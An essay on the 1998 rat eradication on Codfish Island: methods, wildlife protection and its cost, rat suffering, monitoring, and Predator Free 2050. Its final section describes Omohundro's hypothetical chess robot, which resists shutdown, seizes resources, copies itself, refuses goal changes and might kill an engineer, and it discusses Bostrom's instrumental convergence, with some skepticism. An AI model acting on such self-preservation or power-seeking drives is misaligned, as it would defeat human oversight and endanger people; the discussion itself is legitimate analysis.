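The Codfish Island team took most of its method from work New Zealanders had done on other islands over almost 40 years, at first without realizing they were developing a method. The table draws mainly on the history by Towns and Broome.

| Years | Island | Hectares | Rats | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | Maria | 1 | Norway rats | Poison laid by hand to protect seabirds | Unplanned eradication |
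| 1970–75 | Titi | 32 | Norway rats | Poison laid by hand to protect seabirds | Unplanned eradication, discovered years later |
| 1986 | Hawea | 9 | Norway rats | Bait stations | Success |
| 1988 | Breaksea | 170 | Norway rats | Bait stations | Success |
| 1990 | Mokohinau group | up to 73 | Kiore | Helicopter, with gaps filled by hand | Success |
| 1992 | Coppermine | 80 | Kiore | Widely spaced bait stations | Failure |
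| 1996 | Kapiti | 1,965 | Norway rats and kiore | Two helicopter drops | Success |
| 1998 | Codfish | 1,396 | Kiore | Two helicopter drops | Success |

The pessimists at the 1976 symposium had heard that rats seemed to have disappeared from Maria Island. Nobody knew that the rats on Titi Island had disappeared too, because nobody had checked after the poisoning there stopped in 1975. Two government scientists, Rowley Taylor and Bruce Thomas, found out in the early 1980s, when they planned to use Titi for an eradication experiment and caught no rats in six months of trapping.

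Researchers disagreed about how to eradicate rats. Phil Moors of the Wildlife Service had struggled to clear two small islands near Auckland with traps and several poisons, and advised against relying on any single method. Taylor and Thomas wanted to put one good poison within reach of every rat at the same time. On Hawea they set out 73 lengths of drainage pipe as bait stations and left them empty for three weeks so that the rats would get used to them. Once they added brodifacoum, the rats were gone in less than two weeks.

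Breaksea Island was almost 20 times larger and much steeper. The director of Taylor and Thomas's research division doubted that anyone could clear it, and the Department's managers hesitated to pay. Taylor and Thomas went ahead with donated poison, huts built from old government buildings, and young volunteers who cut the tracks. The team ran 743 bait stations, plus six large ones that a helicopter placed on cliffs and rock stacks. After 21 days they believed only two rats were still alive, and that both had already eaten the poison. Two years of checks confirmed the island was clear. A television documentary about the campaign then helped persuade officials and the public that such work was worth the money.

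Bait stations need tracks, which are impractical on large, rugged islands. McFadden tested an alternative on Double Island in 1989, putting dispensers on one half and scattering bait by hand over the other. Both methods eliminated the rats, and scattering was slightly cheaper, which suggested that dropping bait from aircraft could work. In the Mokohinau Islands a year later, a helicopter dropped bait from a firefighting bucket, but most of it landed in a narrow line under the flight path, and people had to fill the gaps on foot. By 1993 McFadden and a helicopter operator had developed a bucket with a spinner that spread the bait more widely. The team tried satellite guidance with it on Cuvier Island that year, but the equipment malfunctioned.

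The Department combined these methods on Kapiti in 1996. *The risks, costs and benefits of using brodifacoum to eradicate rats* describes how staff spread bait over the main island by helicopter and hand, and used bait stations on the small offshore islands. They made two drops, 25 days apart. McClelland's team then practised forecasting the weather and loading helicopters during the 1997 campaigns on Putauhinu and Rarotoka. On McFadden's advice, the team's plan for Codfish Island followed the pattern of two overlapping drops, 15 years after his work on Rurima.

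### What the method depended on

The eradication relied on technology developed for other purposes. Chemical companies had developed brodifacoum because farm and city rats were becoming resistant to older poisons. New Zealand's helicopter firms had built spreading buckets for fertiliser and seed, and their pilots were used to flying straight parallel lines over rough hills. The United States military had launched the navigation satellites. Conservation staff adapted these tools ingeniously, but they could not have produced them on their own. The trouble with Bitrex showed the danger of depending on a supplier that might change its product without telling them.

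The Department also needed a way to retain what it had learned. Broome reports that people from earlier eradications helped to plan each new one, staff for future projects worked on current ones, and each team held a review when it finished. The Island Eradication Advisory Group checked plans before anyone killed an animal. After one eradication failed, some of those involved said they had not voiced their doubts beforehand. The advisory group had seen only the project's documents, which looked adequate. Its members now visit each team late in its planning to check whether it is ready.

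The Department could accept failure more easily on small islands such as Coppermine, where it did not endanger the only large population of kākāpō. The team there deliberately set bait stations 100 metres apart to find out how few it could use, and rats survived. The rugged ground may have been partly to blame, so the result did not show whether the spacing was too wide. But the Department could return later and clear the island from the air. On Codfish Island, it used methods that had already worked elsewhere and paid for extra bait, a spare helicopter and second passes over the cliffs.

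## What was done to protect other animals, and what it cost

Brodifacoum can kill birds and bats as well as rats, and the helicopters spread it over nearly all of Codfish Island. The Department of Conservation mainly asked whether the poison threatened whole populations of *non-target species*, the animals that an eradication may harm by accident. McClelland writes that staff expected some birds to die, particularly young ones, but not enough to affect their populations. Staff were less confident about the kākāpō, the lesser short-tailed bat and the fernbird.

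### Kākāpō

Staff offered harmless bait to some kākāpō, and at least one bird ate it. They had hoped to learn more from the practice drop, but rain washed the bait away in a night. Broome writes that the parrots did not seem interested in the bait, but the species was too rare to rely on that. Staff therefore caught the kākāpō and kept them on another island during the operation.

They could not find every kākāpō. McClelland mentions one male who stayed on Codfish Island throughout, and Broome mentions two birds. Both report that the birds left behind were unharmed. This is weak evidence that kākāpō could live safely among the bait, because even if each bird had a 50% chance of being killed by the poison, two birds would both survive one time in four.

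The case for moving the kākāpō was strong. If the 33 birds known on the island in 1997 had stayed and the poison had killed one in ten, about three would have died. The whole species had raised only six young to independence in the previous 15 years.

### Bats

It was less clear that the bats needed protection. A bat could swallow the poison by eating bait or by eating insects that had fed on it. Captive bats refused the bait. Researchers also fed bait to wētā, large cricket-like insects that the bats hunt, and found that the poison passed through a wētā's gut in less than 12 days. A bat would be harmed only if it ate many insects that had each recently eaten a lot of bait. But nobody had dropped poison from the air on an island with bats before, and Codfish Island was a stronghold of this threatened species, so the Department decided to keep a reserve population.

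Staff first tried to start a second colony of bats by releasing 50 on Ulva Island, 40 kilometres away, without shelter or food. Nobody recorded any of them afterwards. Staff also tried keeping bats torpid in a fridge so they would need less food. This worked, but it was impractical for the 300 to 400 bats they wanted to hold. They then built four aviaries on Codfish Island and kept 386 bats there for nearly three months, covering the aviaries with polythene during the drops. Five to seven people worked only on looking after these bats and monitoring the wild ones.

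Nine captive bats died before the last week. Then 42 more died when one roost box overheated, bringing the losses to 13 per cent. Broome gives approximate figures of 400 bats held and 350 released. Radio tracking and video of the roosts showed no visible losses among the wild bats.

The precaution therefore killed more bats than the poison is known to have killed. The decision was still reasonable because the Department was protecting against the loss of the whole population. If there were 2,000 bats on the island and the poison had a 1 per cent chance of killing them all (both figures are invented), the expected loss would be 20 bats, fewer than the 51 that died in the aviaries. Holding bats in captivity would then make sense only if losing the last members of a population is much worse than losing the same number from a population that can recover.

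### Fernbirds

The poison was most dangerous to fernbirds, and the Department could easily have overlooked them. Nobody had listed fernbirds as vulnerable to bait drops, but earlier work had used other poisons. Because Codfish Island has its own fernbird subspecies, staff decided to check. In 1993 they dropped brodifacoum bait over 25 hectares of fernbird habitat on the mainland. More than 80 per cent of the fernbirds disappeared, while a neighbouring area without bait lost none. In 1996 they repeated the trial with the bait inside stations and saw no effect on the birds.

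Bait stations across the whole island would have protected all the fernbirds, but McClelland had rejected a ground operation on that scale. The Department instead put 416 stations in the 37 hectares where fernbirds were densest, which left the birds elsewhere unprotected.

Staff also looked for a way to keep some fernbirds away from the poison. They could not keep enough in captivity, because the birds are territorial and subordinate ones died, apparently from stress. A first attempt to start another population, on the 12-hectare island of Kaimohu, failed for unknown reasons. Every other suitable island had either predators or a different subspecies of fernbird, so the Department poisoned the rats on Putauhinu to make it safe for the birds, then moved 21 there in November 1997.

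The new population bred and spread. On Codfish Island, however, the poison seems to have killed most of the fernbirds. Nobody counted the deaths, but people recorded very few fernbirds for two years. McClelland thinks the protected block failed because the bait outside it lasted longer than expected. Once the birds near the edge had died, those in the middle expanded their territories into the empty ground, found bait there and died too. A larger block would have had a smaller share of its birds near the edge.

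Two other details probably made the losses worse. The extra strips of bait that kept rats from getting past the boundary reached 25 to 30 metres into the block. If the block was square, they covered between 16 and 19 per cent of it. Bait also lasted longest on the open, boggy ground that fernbirds prefer, where wind and sun dried it into a hard crust and moss held it above the wet soil.

Enough fernbirds survived to rebuild the population. By 2009, according to Broome, they occupied all of their former range on the island, and people had begun to see them in tall forest, usually poor habitat for them. The Department never had to bring birds back from Putauhinu. McClelland argues that the heavy losses still justified the expense of a second population, and he is right, since nobody could have known beforehand that enough birds would survive.

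McClelland also calls the losses of non-target animals "minimal". Most of the island's fernbirds died, so this seems accurate only if losses don't count when the population recovers.

### The birds that stayed

For other birds, the Department relied on what had happened on Kapiti in 1996. Empson and Miskelly's *The risks, costs and benefits of using brodifacoum to eradicate rats* describes trials there with harmless bait containing a fluorescent tracer. Staff then caught birds and checked their mouths and droppings for the tracer. They found that 70 per cent of the weka had eaten bait, as had 56 per cent of the robins, 27 per cent of the saddlebacks and 7 per cent of the little spotted kiwi. Before the real drop, staff took 243 weka out of danger and moved 66 robins to another island. Codfish Island had no weka or robins in 1998.

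Codfish Island had kākā, a large forest parrot, and the Kapiti trials had made the risk to them look too low. Up to 50 kākā used the feeding stations where staff collected droppings, but the droppings contained only a few flecks of tracer, so most of the birds had apparently ignored the bait. Yet Broome reports that 4 of 20 radio-tagged kākā died during the real operation. With so few birds tagged, the true death rate could have been anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. One possible explanation is that kākā learn to treat bait as food if it lies around long enough. On Codfish Island, some bait in sheltered places lasted for months.

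Staff on Codfish Island monitored only bats and fernbirds. They collected eight dead birds of other species, and brodifacoum had probably killed five of them, including a tūī and a kākāriki (a small parakeet). There is no estimate of how many birds died, and these few corpses aren't enough to make one. Judging by the Kapiti results, most populations probably recovered.

The morepork among the dead may have eaten poisoned rats. *The humaneness of rodent pest control* (Mason and Littin, 2003) reports that half of the brodifacoum in a rat's liver remains after about 130 days, and that the poison can build up in predators that eat poisoned rodents. It adds that doses too small to kill may have reduced breeding in some New Zealand owls. A single eradication limits this danger because the supply of poisoned rats soon runs out.

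### Where protection made eradication harder

The fernbird block was a deliberate gap in the aerial bait drop, and a gap like that might have let a family of rats survive. The 416 bait stations held 100 grams each, or about 1.1 kilograms per hectare, compared with the 8 kilograms per hectare that the helicopters were supposed to drop on their first pass. The rats also had to enter a plastic pipe to reach the bait.

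The stations let staff watch the rats' feeding decline. Rats were taking bait from 16 per cent of the stations on the first day and 27 per cent by the third. Within a week the figure had fallen below 5 per cent, and by the end of August it was zero. The decline could have meant that the rats had died or that the survivors had learned to avoid the pellets. So in late September staff replaced the pellets with wax blocks containing a different anticoagulant, bromadiolone, to kill any rats that were avoiding the original bait or poison.

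The quick-decaying bait involved a similar conflict, since it protected fernbirds, bats and kākā but was more vulnerable to rain. Doubling the second drop after the rain helped ensure that all the rats were killed, but it exposed the fernbirds to more poison.

Waiting for the birds on Putauhinu to breed also took time. The Department was willing to delay the eradication for them and make it somewhat riskier, but not to give it up, even though its own trial had shown that most fernbirds outside the protected block would probably die.

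### The budget

By Broome's figures, the campaign cost NZ$500,000, of which NZ$145,000 went on bait and aircraft. The other NZ$355,000, or 71 per cent, went on everything else, including protecting non-target species. The table compares this with five other campaigns in Broome's accounts. An asterisk marks a figure that Broome estimated from budgets or from quantities and approximate prices.

| Island and year | Bait (NZ$) | Aircraft (NZ$) | Other (NZ$) | Total (NZ$) | Other costs as a share | What Broome mentions under "other" |
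|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapiti, 1996 | 110,000* | 31,000* | 395,000* | 536,000 | 74% | Protecting and monitoring non-target species |
| Codfish, 1998 | 85,000 | 60,000* | 355,000* | 500,000* | 71% | Protecting non-target species |
| Tuhua, 2000 | 65,700 | 66,000 | 46,900 | 178,600 | 26% | Salaries |
| Campbell, 2001 | 336,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,184,500 | 2,520,500 | 47% | A trial and checks on the result |
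| Raoul, 2002 | 210,000 | 376,000 | 613,000 | 1,199,000 | 51% | Shipping and salaries |
| Hauturu, 2004 | 210,000 | 88,000 | 452,000 | 750,000 | 60% | NZ$200,000 for consents |

Broome does not break down the NZ$355,000, which presumably also paid for things like storing the bait and housing the team, so we can't conclude that the Department spent 71 per cent of the money on protecting wildlife.

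Tuhua, a volcanic island off the North Island, offers a rough comparison because it is only slightly smaller than Codfish. Its other costs came to about NZ$37 per hectare. At that rate, Codfish Island's would have been about NZ$51,000, which leaves roughly NZ$300,000 for the bats, the fernbirds, the kākāpō and anything else specific to the island. Tuhua's figure includes salaries, but Broome does not mention whether Codfish Island's does. If it doesn't, the true cost of protecting wildlife could be higher, since the bat team alone put in about 15 to 20 months of work. The true cost could also be lower, because Tuhua's helicopters loaded their bait on the mainland, which avoided the expense of storing it on an island.

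The NZ$500,000 may not include the cost of clearing Putauhinu. McClelland reports that this work was paid for from a separate Department fund for conservation projects of special benefit to local Māori. The full cost of protecting the fernbirds would include at least part of that money.

Despite these gaps, the table suggests that a department concerned only with killing rats could have saved a good deal of money on Codfish and Kapiti, the two islands where Broome lists the protection of other species as an expense. Bait and flying made up less than a third of the recorded cost on each.

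### The suffering of the rats

The Department protected kiore, like most other animals, only as a species, which would survive on Stewart Island whatever happened to the rats on Codfish. The plan set no limit on those rats' suffering. McClelland describes trials of how long the bait lasted and how dangerous it was to birds and bats, but no attempt to make the rats' deaths quicker or less painful. The Department had little legal reason to try. In *Animal welfare and pest control*, written at New Zealand's agriculture ministry, Littin and O'Connor note that pests can feel as much pain and distress as domestic animals, but that legislation on their welfare "remains light".

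Much of the evidence on how rats die from brodifacoum comes from an experiment by Littin, O'Connor and Eason (2000), reported in *Comparative effects of brodifacoum on rats and possums*. They gave the poison to caged animals, watched how their behaviour changed and examined the bodies. According to Mason and Littin, the rats died after an average of 7.2 days and were visibly ill for the last three. Of 12 rats, ten had bled into the tissues of the chest and seven into the limb muscles. Blood that collects in an enclosed space usually causes pain, though bleeding itself does not, and people with anticoagulant poisoning have reported severe abdominal pain.

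Mason and Littin report that even rats without paralysis lay prostrate but conscious for an average of 11.4 hours before they died, and sometimes pushed or pulled themselves along the floor.

These were Norway rats, and Mason and Littin warn against assuming that one species suffers exactly as another does. But the radio-collared kiore on Codfish Island died within a similar time, and there is no obvious reason to think their deaths were much easier. If the island had 10,000 rats, as in the earlier illustration, and each was ill for three days, the eradication caused about 82 years of illness in total.

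In MAF Biosecurity New Zealand's *How humane are our pest control tools?* (2010), a panel of experts scored poisons from 1 to 8, with higher scores for worse effects on welfare. Brodifacoum scored 7.5 for rodents, and 1080, the faster poison that kiore had refused on Rurima Island, scored 6. The panel had fairly low confidence in the data on rodents. Well-tested snap traps may be the kindest of the rat-killing methods compared in *An assessment of animal welfare impacts*, a British study, but nobody could have set enough of them on Codfish Island's cliffs to catch every rat.

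Concern for the rats would probably not have changed the choice of poison in 1998, because the poison's delayed effect, which prolonged their suffering, also stopped them from learning to avoid the bait. But the Department's choice of winter, made for other reasons, did spare some animals. Poisoning usually leaves the young of dead females to starve in the nest, and few if any kiore had young in that season.

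### Whether the killing was justified

A movement called *compassionate conservation* holds that conservationists should value each wild animal for its own sake, not just populations. Its first principle is to do no harm. Its advocates, including the ecologist Arian Wallach, have called for an end to "killing in the name of conservation". They argue that killing does certain harm to animals for an often uncertain benefit to a species or ecosystem. This argument has some force for the kākāpō on Codfish Island, because nobody knew how much rats contributed to their poor breeding. It is much weaker for seabirds and plants, which had already recovered on other islands after people removed the rats.

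Batavia, Nelson and Wallach (2020) take a milder position in *The moral residue of conservation*. They discuss American wildlife officials who shot more than 2,400 barred owls to help the threatened northern spotted owl. The officials could not fulfil both their duty to protect the threatened species and their duty not to kill sentient animals. Batavia and colleagues accept that killing may be the best decision in such a case, but they hold that the violated duty remains as a "moral residue" and that grief is the fitting response.

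Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist, because they think morality cannot require the impossible. On this view, if killing the owls was the best choice, the officials had no duty to spare them. Batavia and colleagues reply that saying someone "ought" to do something is not always an instruction to do it. A person can sensibly think that they ought to clean the house and ought to wash the car, even though they cannot do both at once. This reply is partly persuasive, since people do regret the harm caused by decisions they would make again.

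Batavia and colleagues do not excuse every killing that has a good purpose. They consider it "simply wrong" to keep killing rabbits in Australia where the killing doesn't work. That objection doesn't apply to the Codfish Island eradication, because it succeeded. The failed trial of widely spaced bait stations on Coppermine Island is a harder case. It was a single experiment, not a policy of futile killing, but the Department learned from it by poisoning rats.

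Batavia and colleagues hypothesize that grief may push people to look harder for ways to avoid such choices in future. They also think that indifference to harm is wrong in itself, whatever grief achieves. Their view would not have spared any rats on Codfish Island once the Department had decided to act, but it might have given people a stronger reason to look for a more humane poison beforehand, and to take quarantine seriously afterwards so that nobody had to repeat the killing.

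Conservationists' main reply to the stricter view is that sparing introduced predators harms more animals than killing them does. *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* (Hayward, Callen and colleagues, 2019) points to the native animals that cats and foxes kill every day in Australia. For Codfish Island, the comparison depends on the period it covers. The Department killed one generation of rats, which would otherwise have gone on eating eggs and chicks year after year, as would their descendants. A full count would also have to include the later rats that were never born, and it is unclear whether that is a harm or a benefit to them.

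Hayward and colleagues also claim that professionals almost always kill more humanely than wild animals kill each other. That may be true of a good shot with a rifle, but it is doubtful for brodifacoum, since a chick attacked by a rat is unlikely to take three days to die.

Some supporters of compassionate conservation would allow some killing. Coghlan and Cardilini's *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate* concludes that the movement leaves room for some differences in values and scientific judgement. Many other conservationists accept that the suffering matters. The Turnstone's *Toxic legacy*, an essay by a New Zealand conservationist, calls brodifacoum "one of the least humane ways to kill rats" but defends its use on islands because it has saved species from extinction.

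*Killing with compassion*, a reply to critics of eradication, holds that the killing should be as humane as possible but that the conservation goal should prevail. Under this principle, the animals' suffering can be a reason to choose one effective method over another, but never a reason to stop an eradication. *Embracing the Ethics of Conservation*, a statement by Island Conservation, which carries out eradications, says that in most cases only lethal methods are effective enough. On Codfish Island in 1998, the Department knew of only one method it could trust to kill every rat, so the principle would have made no difference. It would matter if someone developed an equally reliable poison that killed less painfully.

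## What happened afterwards and when the work stopped

The killing on Codfish Island was over within weeks, but the Department of Conservation did not declare the island free of rats until December 2000. McClelland's team deliberately did very little for most of the two years in between.

### Establishing that no rats were left

Empty traps, however many, could not prove that the eradication had succeeded, though a single rat would have shown that it had failed. If a few rats had survived the bait, a search in September 1998 would probably have missed them. Broome explains that the usual practice is to wait about two years so that any survivors can breed until there are enough to detect.

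Suppose two rats survive, and one trap set for one night has a 1 in 50,000 chance of catching any particular rat on the island (both figures are invented). If there are *n* rats, a search of 1,000 trap-nights catches *n*/50 of them on average, and the chance of catching none is about e^(−*n*/50). With two rats, the search catches nothing 96 per cent of the time. If the rats multiply sixteenfold each summer, there are 512 after two summers, and the same search is almost certain to catch at least one.

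Waiting therefore makes a search that catches nothing much more informative. If the team had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the drop had failed, an empty search straight afterwards would have lowered that chance only to 19 per cent, while one after two summers of fast breeding would have lowered it almost to zero. If the rats had only quadrupled each summer, there would have been 32 of them, and an empty search would have left a 12 per cent chance of failure.

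McClelland saw no reason to pay for intensive monitoring straight after the drop, since nobody could confirm success for two years. His team planned to watch the kākāpō feeding stations, which had always attracted rats. But after the parrots returned, their managers temporarily phased out the extra food, so in March 2000 staff instead set 180 traps in lines of ten around the island, totalling 1,000 trap-nights, and caught nothing. The team still waited for feeding to resume in September and watched the stations for at least three more months before declaring success.

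People have since reported several possible rat sightings. The Department dismissed some and set traps after others, again catching nothing. The years since 2000 are better evidence that the rats are gone than the original search was, because even a slow-breeding population would have become obvious by now. But the team had to stop searching while a little doubt remained, and that doubt would have given a single-minded optimiser a reason to continue.

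### Keeping rats out

After the rats were killed, the work shifted to quarantine. Codfish Island has resident staff, and nobody may land without a permit, so the Department can hold every visitor to strict standards. Rarotoka, which the team cleared in 1997, is uninhabited and easier to reach, and McClelland considers it a greater risk. On Putauhinu, the muttonbirding families run the quarantine themselves. They also did most of the checking for rats there after the poisoning, because they spend up to eight weeks on the island each year and would soon have noticed one.

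Even good quarantine may eventually fail. If the chance of a rat getting ashore were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one arrival between 1998 and 2026 would have been about 25 per cent. So the Department must also be ready to catch a new rat before it breeds, which is why staff set traps after doubtful sightings. On Pomona Island, in a South Island lake, a local trust keeps traps set all the time because rats can swim there from the shore.

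The Department stopped killing rats on Codfish Island because none were left, and it would start again if one arrived.

### Kākāpō and petrels

In 1995 there were 51 known kākāpō, only 20 of them female. By June 2009 there were 125, most of which lived on Codfish Island or had come from it. The total was a little under 250 in 2025. On 1 September 2026 it reached 325, according to the Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026). That count includes 90 chicks from the 2026 breeding season, the first in four years. Early in the recovery programme, producing that many chicks took 16 years.

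It is hard to tell how much of this growth was due to removing the rats. Broome reports that before 1998, the people who watched the nests by video also used devices to scare kiore away. If they usually succeeded, removing the rats may have saved few chicks at first. It certainly saved labour, which mattered more as the number of nests grew.

More than 98 per cent of adult kākāpō on Codfish Island already survived each year when kiore were present, so their high survival came from moving them away from the cats on Stewart Island, rather than from the eradication. Infertility and poor hatching still limit the species' recovery, and removing rats does not address either problem.

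The effect of removing the rats is hard to separate from the effects of other care, because staff fed the birds, looked after their nests, treated sick ones and moved some to new islands in the same years that Codfish was free of rats. The other two breeding populations also live on islands that the Department protects from predators, so no group of kākāpō received the same care among rats. In 2026 staff tried giving less extra food and checking eggs and chicks less often, which may help to show what feeding and nest care contribute.

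Cook's petrels are a better test because people did not feed them or guard their nests in the same way. Their breeding success on Hauturu rose sharply after the Department removed the kiore in 2004. Cats had been gone for more than 20 years by then, so their removal can't explain the change.

The petrels on Codfish Island also recovered, to more than 1,000 breeding pairs by 2003 and an estimated 5,000 by 2008. Broome credits the successive removal of weka, possums and kiore, and nobody can say how much each removal contributed. Breeding alone cannot explain the apparent fivefold rise in five years, since a pair raises at most one chick a year and young petrels take several years to start breeding. The 2003 figure was a minimum, and the later survey probably found birds that earlier ones had missed.

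Observations of the rest of the island are mostly casual. McClelland reports more insects, small birds, lizards and seedlings, and in 1999 someone found broad-billed prions, another small seabird, in burrows there for the first time in over 60 years. The fernbirds also recovered. But McClelland's team did not measure these benefits systematically, because doing so would very likely have cost more than the eradication. Broome finds the same gap in all eight campaigns he describes, and suggests one cause is a lack of clear, measurable goals for the islands.

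The Department checked that the rats were gone much more carefully than it checked what their absence had achieved. Unlike the goal of restoring the island, the goal of removing every rat gave the team a definite point at which to stop.

### Campbell Island

People stopped killing rats once Codfish Island was clear, but a rat-free Codfish was only an instrumental goal, and the Department was still far from achieving its final goals. It was already preparing for a much larger island, Campbell Island, where it ran a bait trial in 1999, more than a year before it declared the Codfish eradication a success.

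Campbell Island covers 11,300 hectares and lies 700 kilometres south of the mainland. Norway rats arrived soon after people discovered the island in 1810. McClelland led the eradication in 2001. The island was about four times larger than any that people had tried to clear of rodents before, and winter weather there would rarely allow long spells of flying.

The team therefore gave up the second drop. Pilots overlapped their flight lines by half, so each strip of ground got two passes of 3 kilograms per hectare. The total of 6 kilograms per hectare was less than a third of the amount used on Codfish. In the 1999 trial the team had spread harmless bait containing a tracer over 600 hectares at this low rate, and every rat it examined had eaten some. During the real operation, whenever bad weather stopped flying for more than two nights, pilots put extra bait along the edge of the finished area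 in case rats had crossed into ground where the bait had already decayed.

The Campbell Island eradication worked. Campbell Island teal, a flightless duck that had survived on a nearby islet, now breed there without further help. Snipe returned on their own from another islet within two years. The campaign cost NZ$276 per hectare in 2009 prices, compared with NZ$463 on Codfish Island, partly because fewer other species needed protection. The cost rose to NZ$492 per hectare in the next campaign, on remote Raoul Island.

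The Department cleared Raoul Island of rats in 2002 and Hauturu in 2004. On Raoul, rats had been eating the seeds of wild grapes. Staff feared that the vines would spread once the rats were gone, so they removed every grape plant they knew of. On Taukihepa, where the 1960s disaster happened, the plan in 2006 was to kill the ship rats and then the introduced weka. The rat poison killed only about half the weka, fewer than usual, and the team dropped the plan to kill the rest.

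### Predator Free 2050

In 2016 the government adopted a much larger goal, to rid the whole country of its most damaging introduced predators by 2050. The current plan for the programme, Predator Free 2050, is the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026). The programme targets possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels, feral cats and all three species of rat, including kiore. Mice and hedgehogs are listed for research.

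| Place | Hectares | Multiple of Codfish Island | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codfish Island | 1,396 | 1 | Cleared of rats in 1998 |
| Campbell Island | 11,300 | 8 | Cleared of rats in 2001 |
| Auckland Island | 46,000 | 33 | Preparing |
| Stewart Island | 186,000 | 133 | Trials under way |
| Mainland backcountry | 8,500,000 | about 6,100 | To be cleared by 2050 |

On the mainland, the plan also uses a weaker standard than eradication. Its goal for the backcountry is *elimination*, which allows new animals to keep arriving as long as they do not breed. Its timeline has the last operation in Auckland "close to completion" in the second half of the 2040s.

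Nobody has published a reliable total cost. Cost assessments are among the plan's tasks for the years to 2030. Norbury, Glen and colleagues' *Insights paper* (2024), a review for the Department, did not attempt a full estimate, mainly because the tools to eradicate most of the species do not exist. At Campbell Island's cost per hectare, eradication in the backcountry would cost about NZ$2.3 billion in 2009 prices. That figure excludes farms, cities and the cost of keeping animals from returning.

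Current spending is far smaller. The New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) announces NZ$10 million over five years for Auckland and mentions NZ$5.5 million for Wellington. The Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) adds NZ$3.9 million over three years for the area around Dunedin.

Most predator work on the mainland is still control rather than eradication. In 2026 the South Island's beech forests dropped a huge crop of seed, which feeds rats and, through them, stoats. The New Zealand Government responded by promising NZ$14.1 million for poisoning and trapping across about 367,000 hectares (*Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife*, 2026). The Department of Conservation expects to control predators on a million hectares in 2026/27, more than ever before.

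The programme has already missed a major target. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 progress report 2021–2023* lists clearing all mammalian predators from uninhabited offshore islands as a goal for 2025, but they remain on Auckland Island, which is uninhabited. Another 2025 goal was a scientific breakthrough that could eradicate at least one small predator from the mainland. Norbury and colleagues judged in 2024 that existing methods might plausibly eradicate possums and perhaps ferrets, but not stoats, weasels, feral cats, ship rats or Norway rats. The new goals for 2030 are more modest, such as freeing one city of predators and making half the population aware of the programme. In May 2025 the government announced that it would close Predator Free 2050 Ltd, the company that had managed the project, and hand the work to the Department, according to the encyclopedia article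 *Predator Free 2050*.

Critics disagree about what is wrong. Norbury and colleagues cite several published warnings that removing some predators may let others multiply, as mice can when ship rats disappear. They also find no evidence that trapping alone can eradicate stoats or rodents, although communities often hear that it can. SPCA New Zealand, the animal-welfare charity, supports protecting native wildlife but wants the money to go first to more humane ways of killing. Te Tira Whakamātaki, a Māori environmental organisation, objects to underfunding and to how the programme is governed, and wants more investment in communities and less reliance on technology.

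### What held each enlargement in check

Permission to clear Codfish Island did not extend to Campbell Island, so the Department of Conservation had to write a new plan and persuade ministers to pay for it. The same applies to each stage of Predator Free 2050, and money limits the work. In the department's summary of submissions on the 2026 plan, people named uncertain funding as the biggest barrier to taking part.

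Public consent can expand a programme as well as restrain it. The McGuinness Institute (2025), a think tank that questioned the plan, quotes the Department's proposal in 2025 to leave feral cats off the target list. Many of the 3,398 submissions asked for them to be included. RNZ's *'Stone cold killer' feral cats added to Predator Free 2050 strategy* (2025) describes how the minister decided in November to add them, days after the broadcaster had reminded readers of the prime minister's broken promise to do so. About 40 per cent of households have a pet cat, and the plan promises that pet cats will never be a target.

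Predator Free NZ's *Awareness and perceptions of Predator Free 2050 research 2026* (2026) found that 79 per cent of New Zealanders supported the programme's goal, though only 42 per cent had heard of the programme. Many supporters had evidently only just learned of the idea, so their approval is weak evidence of how they would react to poison near their homes.

The survival of kiore elsewhere made their loss on Codfish Island acceptable to most local Māori, and a similar compromise followed in the north. Under an agreement with Ngātiwai, the Department removed kiore from some islands and left the kiore on Mauitaha and Araara under the tribe's guardianship. Norbury and colleagues recommend this as a model for other places where Māori treasure the animals, and Te Tira Whakamātaki also asks for respect for kiore in such places. But the 2026 target list includes kiore and mentions no exception.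 This kind of limit is easy to respect on one island but gets harder as the programme grows, because a national eradication would leave no kiore anywhere in the country. The species would still survive in the Pacific and Southeast Asia, but Māori would lose the animals their ancestors brought.

The main restraint on the programme has probably been that nobody yet knows how to complete an eradication on the mainland. Norbury and colleagues advise against any national roll-out until research shows that eradication there is feasible for at least one species, without unintended ecological harm. On the islands, the Department's ambitions grew about as fast as its methods improved. Reviews, budgets and negotiations delayed and changed the work on Codfish, Campbell and Hauturu, but did not prevent any of the three eradications. If someone invents a cheap and reliable way to kill every rat on the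 mainland, restraining the programme will depend much more on those checks.

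## How a single-minded optimiser would treat the same task

A single-minded optimiser in charge of the Codfish Island campaign would consider bats, budgets and other people's objections only if they affected its score. The theory of how such an agent would behave comes mostly from argument rather than experiment, and one of the theory's first examples was a chess-playing robot.

### Means that suit almost any end

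In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also steal resources and break into other machines to copy itself. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would not let anyone change its goal to include checkers, since it would then play less chess. Although it has no wish to hurt anyone, it might even kill an engineer who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

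In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the argument, while people at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a university blog post, is also dismissive. There is good reason to doubt the example, because an ordinary chess program considers only legal moves and board positions, so it cannot plan to prevent a power cut. Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that can predict how events in the wider world will affect its goal, which a program that only draws flight lines for a helicopter cannot do.

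The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which he calls the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, for example. They do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of other things they want.

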